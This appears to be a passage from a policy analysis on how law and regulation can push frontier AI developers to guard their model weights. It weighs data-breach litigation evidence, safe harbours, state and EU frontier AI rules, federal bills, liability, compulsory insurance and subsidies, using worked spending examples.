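*Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti, 2014) covers more than 230 federal lawsuits from 2000 to 2010. The odds of a lawsuit were 3.5 times higher when people had suffered financial harm, and six times lower when the company had offered them free credit monitoring. Companies settled 30% more often when the plaintiffs alleged a financial loss, or when a court had allowed them to sue as a group.

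Victims who can't show a loss have much weaker cases. The law professor Daniel Solove writes on his blog, TeachPrivacy, that most courts dismiss data-breach claims for lack of harm. Appeals courts have disagreed about what counts as harm. According to Vaaler and Greenwood, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled in 2017 that customers of the insurer CareFirst could sue over the theft of sensitive information, while another federal appeals court had taken the opposite view in 2012.

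The credit-monitoring result suggests that a company might avoid lawsuits more cheaply by helping victims than by preventing breaches. It is only a correlation, however, and companies that offer monitoring may also handle breaches better in other ways. Few victims seem to use the service, and fewer than 10% of the people affected by the ChoicePoint breach accepted it. *Optimal security investment* (Romanosky, Sharp and Acquisti, 2014) applies the economics of accident law to this choice between spending before a breach and spending after it.

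None of these studies compares companies' security before and after they became liable to their customers. They show when victims are likely to sue or settle, but not whether the threat of a lawsuit made data safer.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour exempts a company from some legal duty or liability if it has taken specified precautions. Many notification laws have one for encryption, so a company that loses encrypted data does not have to tell its customers. Murciano-Goroff cites a 2011 study by Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker, which found that hospitals encrypted more of their data in states with notification laws. Companies may respond more readily to a definite reward for a specific precaution than to a general fear of bad publicity.

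Under such a rule, a company may take the rewarded precaution and neglect others. Encryption, for example, doesn't protect data from an employee who is allowed to read it. Ohio adopted a broader safe harbour in 2018. It gives companies a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if they follow a recognised security framework, such as one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

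A safe harbour can raise or lower security, depending on how much liability a company would otherwise face. Suppose there is no trade-secret law, and a theft costs the developer in the baseline example $1 billion and outsiders another $3 billion. The table shows how much the developer spends on security, in millions of dollars a year, if it must pay some share of the outsiders' loss. The last column adds a safe harbour that removes this liability if the developer spends at least $60 million a year.

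| Share of outsiders' loss the developer pays | Spending without safe harbour | Chance of theft without safe harbour | Spending with safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 6% | 50 |
| 5% | 54 | 5.6% | 60 |
| 50% | 85 | 3.8% | 60 |
| 100% | 110 | 3% | 60 |

When the developer pays only 5% of the loss, it spends a little more under the safe harbour, and the chance of theft falls from 5.6% to 5.1%. When it would otherwise pay the whole loss, the same rule lets it cut its spending by almost half. Lawmakers would therefore need to set a demanding standard if victims could easily win their cases, but even a modest standard might help if they could not.

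### From customer records to weights

People harmed by stolen weights would probably recover very little in damages. A company that loses customer records usually has a list of the people affected, but no such list exists for the future victims of a stolen model. A hospital hit by a cyberattack might have to prove that the attacker used a stolen model, that the model came from a particular developer, and that the developer's poor security made the theft possible. The developer could reply that an open-weight model would have served the attacker just as well.

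A regulator can impose a fine without a victim having to prove anything, but only if it finds out about the theft. To make the developer in the example act as if it bore the outsiders' whole $3 billion loss, the fine would have to be $6 billion if regulators learned of half of all thefts, and $30 billion if they learned of one in ten. Even a very rich company might be unable to pay $30 billion.

Very large fines would also give the developer a reason to hide a theft. According to Murciano-Goroff, the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) found that notification laws reduced identity theft more when they capped civil penalties. This may be because companies facing smaller penalties tell their customers sooner. But a cap may also weaken their incentive to prevent breaches.

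The duty to notify usually begins when a company discovers a breach, so a developer could avoid it by not looking for thefts. Home Depot missed its breach for months, even though criminals must use or sell stolen card numbers to profit from them, which can expose the theft. A foreign state could run stolen weights on its own computers for years without revealing the theft. A notification law for weights would therefore do little unless developers also had to monitor their systems.

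It would also be hard to tell whether the law was working. The United States had 1,579 reported data breaches in 2017, enough for researchers to compare states and years. In the earlier example, five developers that each face a 5% yearly chance of theft would together have about one theft every four years. A law that halved the risk would prevent only about one theft every eight years, so researchers would have to measure the developers' security directly, as Murciano-Goroff did with website software.

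In other respects, a few frontier developers should be easier to regulate than thousands of companies that hold personal data. Vaaler and Greenwood think state notification laws may have failed because their standards are inconsistent and too little information reaches the public. One national agency could apply the same standard to every frontier developer and inspect each one. The Kansas City Fed's study also suggests that companies may need oversight before they comply with notification laws, and oversight is more practical when there are only a few companies.

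The agency would also make better use of a notice than most consumers do. In one survey, 44% of identity-theft victims had ignored breach-notification letters. An agency with expert staff could warn other developers that used the same supplier, or tell hospitals and power companies to prepare for attacks. Incident-reporting laws for frontier developers similarly send reports to officials rather than to customers.

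The agency could also penalise weak security found during an inspection, without waiting for a theft or tracing a victim. *Data Breach (Regulatory) Effects* argues that disclosure rules should be part of a broader system of cybersecurity regulation. The case for this is stronger for model weights because a theft may never be discovered. But inspectors would need enough expertise to recognise poor security at a frontier developer, and the studies of data breaches provide little evidence about how well inspectors would do this, because most of the duties studied apply only after a breach.

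## Joining legal protection to a duty of security

A government that wants the savings from trade-secret law without the neglect of security can leave that law unchanged and separately require developers to guard their weights. A developer that fell short would be accountable to the state but would keep its right to sue the thief, which it can lose under the reasonable-measures test.

### A minimum on top of the law

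In the example with two threats, the law leads the developer to cut its security spending from $50 million a year to $20 million, which doubles the chance of theft by a foreign state. A required minimum of $50 million prevents the cut. With this minimum, society is always better off than it would be without the law. It is also better off than with the law alone if theft by a state would cost outsiders more than $1 billion. The table extends the calculation to higher minimums. E is the outsiders' loss from theft by a state, and all amounts are in millions of dollars.

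| Required spending | Yearly chance of theft by a state | Cost to society, leaving out outsiders | Better than the law alone if E is above | Best level of spending if E is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the developer spends 20) | 3% | 50 | – | 0 |
| 50 | 1.5% | 65 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 80 | 1% | 90 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 110 | 0.75% | 117.5 | 3,000 | 15,000 |

A regulator can be badly wrong about E and still do some good. If it requires $50 million in security spending because it believes a theft would cost outsiders $3 billion, the rule is an improvement as long as the true cost is more than $1 billion.

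The regulator needs to understand security better, because the calculation assumes that it can check whether the developer spent the money and whether the money protected the weights. Many of the controls that developers added in 2026 also serve to contain the developers' own models, so an accountant would struggle to work out how much of a budget went on weight security.

A rule that requires a set amount of spending also penalizes developers that achieve the same security for less. A developer that found a way to reduce the chance of theft to 1.5% for $35 million would still have to spend another $15 million to comply. The regulator could instead require a result, for example that a hired team imitating a state's hackers fails to reach the weights. It would then need staff who can judge whether the team made a serious attempt.

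### What three states require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are the main American laws on frontier developers. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes them as sharing one core template. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and impose their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

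| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Published framework covering weight security | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

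None of the three sets a minimum level of weight security. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, its practices for securing unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. The developer chooses the practices, so it can avoid a penalty by committing to weak ones and following them.

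The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If most developers adopted the SL3 controls, a developer that ignored them would need to explain why.

The reporting duty has a large gap. In Illinois, the theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the same condition from SB 53. (The definition separately covers catastrophic harm, such as an AI-enabled cyberattack that does more than $1 billion in damage.) So a developer that finds a foreign state has copied its weights does not have to report the theft until someone gets hurt, and even then it may never learn that its model was involved.

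New York's law once went further. According to the National Law Review, what appears to be the original version would have required developers to report the theft of weights. The legislature then brought the law closer to California's. New York's current definition still mentions weights and probably has the same injury condition, because the two laws share a template.

The penalties are small next to the cost of security. In the two-threat example, the developer saves $15 million a year by ignoring a $50 million minimum. If a fine were sure to be imposed, $1 million a year would make the developer obey a minimum of no more than $26 million, and $3 million a year would make it obey a minimum of about $31 million. An attorney general might be able to count several violations, and a developer may fear the bad publicity more than the fine. But the cost of these fines alone would not make the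 developer meet the $50 million minimum.

Illinois's audit comes closest to an inspection. Every year, a large developer must hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest, and it may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and must assess the company's internal controls and describe any material departures from the law's requirements. The developer then publishes the report with redactions. But the auditor mainly compares the company's conduct with the law and the company's own framework, so a developer with a modest framework could pass without anyone testing its security by trying to steal the weights.

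Illinois also preserves rights and remedies under other laws, so a developer that violates the act can still sue a thief. An unfavorable audit might give the thief's lawyers evidence that the developer's measures were unreasonable, though redactions would limit what they learned.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to naming the attackers their security should stop, including insiders, outside groups that don't work for a state and any others they expect, and to adopting protections to match.

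The named groups resemble the attackers that SL3 should stop. The code covers state attackers only if the developer expects them, so whether it covers the most important threat in the example is open to argument. Still, the code calls for developers to design their security around an attacker, whereas the American laws mainly require them to describe their practices.

The code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. This makes economic sense, since guarding such a model does little for outsiders. Developers commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of becoming aware of it, even if it has not yet caused an injury.

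A company that breaks the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million. A fine that large would make a $50 million minimum worth obeying even if regulators caught only one violation in 40.

### What Washington has done

The federal government has focused much more on what new models can do than on who might steal them. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary arrangement for developers to give agencies access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before broader release. According to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), the order rules out any mandatory licence or preclearance. The order also sets up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, which could help developers and many others.

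In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), Representative Josh Gottheimer objected that the order's "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth". He announced the American AI Security Act on 18 September and introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to let the National Security Agency (NSA) examine covered models for 30 days before release, and possibly for another 30. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or weapons. Officials could learn from these reviews which weights most need guarding, but MeriTalk reports no requirement to guard them.

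Other proposals come closer to the subject:

- The AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report the theft of weights to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering it, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. This would close the gap in the state laws.
- A draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require safety frameworks and two outside audits a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, as Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report. At that rate, 15 days of fines would wipe out the developer's yearly saving in the example. The draft would also suspend state laws on AI model development for three years.
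- The FRONTIER Act was still changing at the end of November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that its co-author Lori Trahan wanted broader incident reporting, and wanted to override only those state laws that are less strict.

### Liability to the people harmed

Instead of telling developers how much security to buy, a government could make them pay for the harm that others do with stolen weights. In a 1984 article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell, the economist behind the model of safes and iron bars, compared the two approaches. He identified four considerations:

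- Knowledge: liability works better if the company knows more than the regulator about the risk and the cost of reducing it, because the company then makes the decision.
- Ability to pay: regulation works better if the harm could exceed the company's assets, because nobody can collect the rest.
- Escape from suit: regulation works better if victims often can't discover or prove who was responsible.
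- Administrative cost: liability is usually cheaper to run, because courts deal only with cases where someone has suffered harm, while regulators have to check everyone.

Developers may be unable to pay for all the harm that stolen weights cause, and they may escape suit. Both are strong reasons not to rely on liability. Suppose the law has deterred rivals and insiders, and a theft by a state would cost outsiders $20 billion. A developer that expected to pay all of it would spend $127 million a year on security. If it could pay only $5 billion, it would spend $63 million. If victims also traced the harm and won in only one case out of ten, it would spend $27 million, close to the $20 million it would spend with no liability.

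It is harder to say which party knows more. The developer knows its own servers and which controls would slow its researchers. An intelligence agency knows more about what foreign states are attempting, since most of their operations never become public. Neither can estimate the harm to outsiders very well. This split in knowledge between developer and agency is an argument for letting the agency specify which attackers a developer has to withstand, while the developer finds the cheapest way to do so.

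The administrative saving is small here, because there are so few frontier developers to inspect.

Shavell saw a case for using regulation and liability together. In the example, a developer facing a $50 million minimum and weak liability spends the minimum. If liability were strong enough to justify spending $63 million, the developer would spend that instead. Liability therefore helps protect against a regulator setting the standard too low.

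The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill as introduced in February 2026, would shield a developer from liability for critical harms caused by its model if the developer did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer that was merely careless with its weights could qualify. Such a shield would be easier to defend if the developer had to pass a security test to get it.

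### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could cover harm that exceeds a developer's assets. Many countries require drivers to insure against injuring other people, partly because a driver may be unable to pay a victim. A similar rule for AI developers would have to require policies to cover outsiders' losses and forbid the usual exclusion for attacks by states, which are the most important potential thieves.

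As with cyber insurance, a flat premium would give the developer no reason to spend more than its $20 million. If the insurer charged less for better security, the developer would treat the insured part of the outsiders' loss as its own. But liability insurance pays only when somebody is liable, so if victims can't trace their injuries to stolen weights, the insurer will rarely have to pay and will have little reason to inspect the servers.

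Private insurers may also refuse to cover a $20 billion loss they can't price. The United States handled a similar problem with nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act. Each reactor operator buys private liability insurance, and if an accident costs more than the policy covers, all the operators contribute to a second layer of coverage.

Five frontier developers could share losses in the same way. Assuming that victims always proved their claims and each developer paid a fifth of a $20 billion loss, however careful it had been, a developer would spend about $57 million a year on security. This is less than half of what it would spend if it bore the loss alone, but the developers would gain a reason to complain about a careless member. They know better than any insurer what good security looks like, though they are rivals and may not want to open their data centres to each other.

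### Help from the government

Governments can also supply some of the security themselves. This makes the most sense against foreign states, which no company can deter by threatening a lawsuit. RAND expected developers to need help from national-security agencies to reach SL5.

A bipartisan House bill from June 2025 would direct the NSA to write an AI security playbook (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation*, 2025). Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a Senate version, which ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems* describes as a response to foreign theft. The playbook is meant to cover weight theft and insider threats, and SC Media reports that the NSA would have to write it with major developers, national laboratories and other agencies.

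Good guidance is a best-shot public good, since the NSA can write it once for every developer to use. Suppose it made security twice as efficient, so that halving the chance of theft took the first $5 million of spending rather than the first $10 million. The developer in the example would cut its budget from $20 million to $16 million, but the chance of theft by a state would still fall from 3% to 2.1%. Guidance that useful would be well worth writing, but developers that already employ excellent security staff may learn little from it, and the most valuable information, such as which hacking group is currently targeting them, would probably be too secret to publish.

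Subsidies are a more expensive way to get the same result as a minimum. For the developer to choose to spend $50 million a year, taxpayers would have to cover three quarters of it, or $37.5 million. The developer's own cost, including its expected loss, would fall from $50 million to $27.5 million, so taxpayers would be giving a rich company money on top of the benefit it already gets from the law. They would also be helping to pay for the $20 million of security it would have bought anyway. A subsidy is easier to justify for research on secure hardware, which no single developer has enough reason to fund.

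### Objections to a minimum

Critics of security rules worry that companies will produce documents instead of protection. In the worst version of the example, the developer keeps its $20 million of useful security and spends the other $30 million on policies, certificates and consultants. The cost to society is then 80 + 0.03E, which is $30 million more than under the law alone, whatever the value of E.

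A developer required to spend $50 million on security has some reason to spend it well, because effective security would also save it $15 million a year in expected losses. But it may prefer ineffective controls if only the effective ones slow research. Inspectors are more likely to notice this if they attack the system than if they only read about it.

A fixed minimum is also hardest on smaller developers. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $50 million is a tenth of that revenue. The state laws spare such companies the framework and audit duties, but a company below the revenue threshold could still own weights as dangerous as a larger rival's. A thief would probably choose the less guarded copy. Legislators could base the duty on what the model can do and subsidise the companies that can't afford to comply. A small developer could also rent space on servers that already meet the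 standard.

The threshold of 10²⁶ calculations will also become outdated. If the fourfold yearly fall in training costs that Ord cites came entirely from needing less computation, a developer could match a model at today's threshold a year later with 2.5 × 10²⁵ calculations and have no duties. A list of required controls also becomes outdated once attackers find ways around it. Illinois requires developers to review their frameworks every year, and from 2029 its emergency-management agency will report yearly on any changes the law needs. A yearly attack by a skilled team would adapt faster because the team could use current methods.

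Finally, thieves could steal the weights from a regulator. If an agency kept its own copy and faced a 1% yearly chance of having it stolen, that risk would undo about two thirds of what the $50 million minimum had achieved. Developers may also fear what officials would do with closer knowledge of their models. In June 2026, export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two of its models, and the Commerce Department rescinded the controls at the end of the month. Lau and colleagues report that members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls.

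These objections apply more strongly to government testing of models' capabilities than to inspections of developers' security. An inspector can check access logs, network limits and locked doors without a copy of the weights. Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on the premises and prohibit them from copying or removing anything, and a security regulator could accept the same restrictions.
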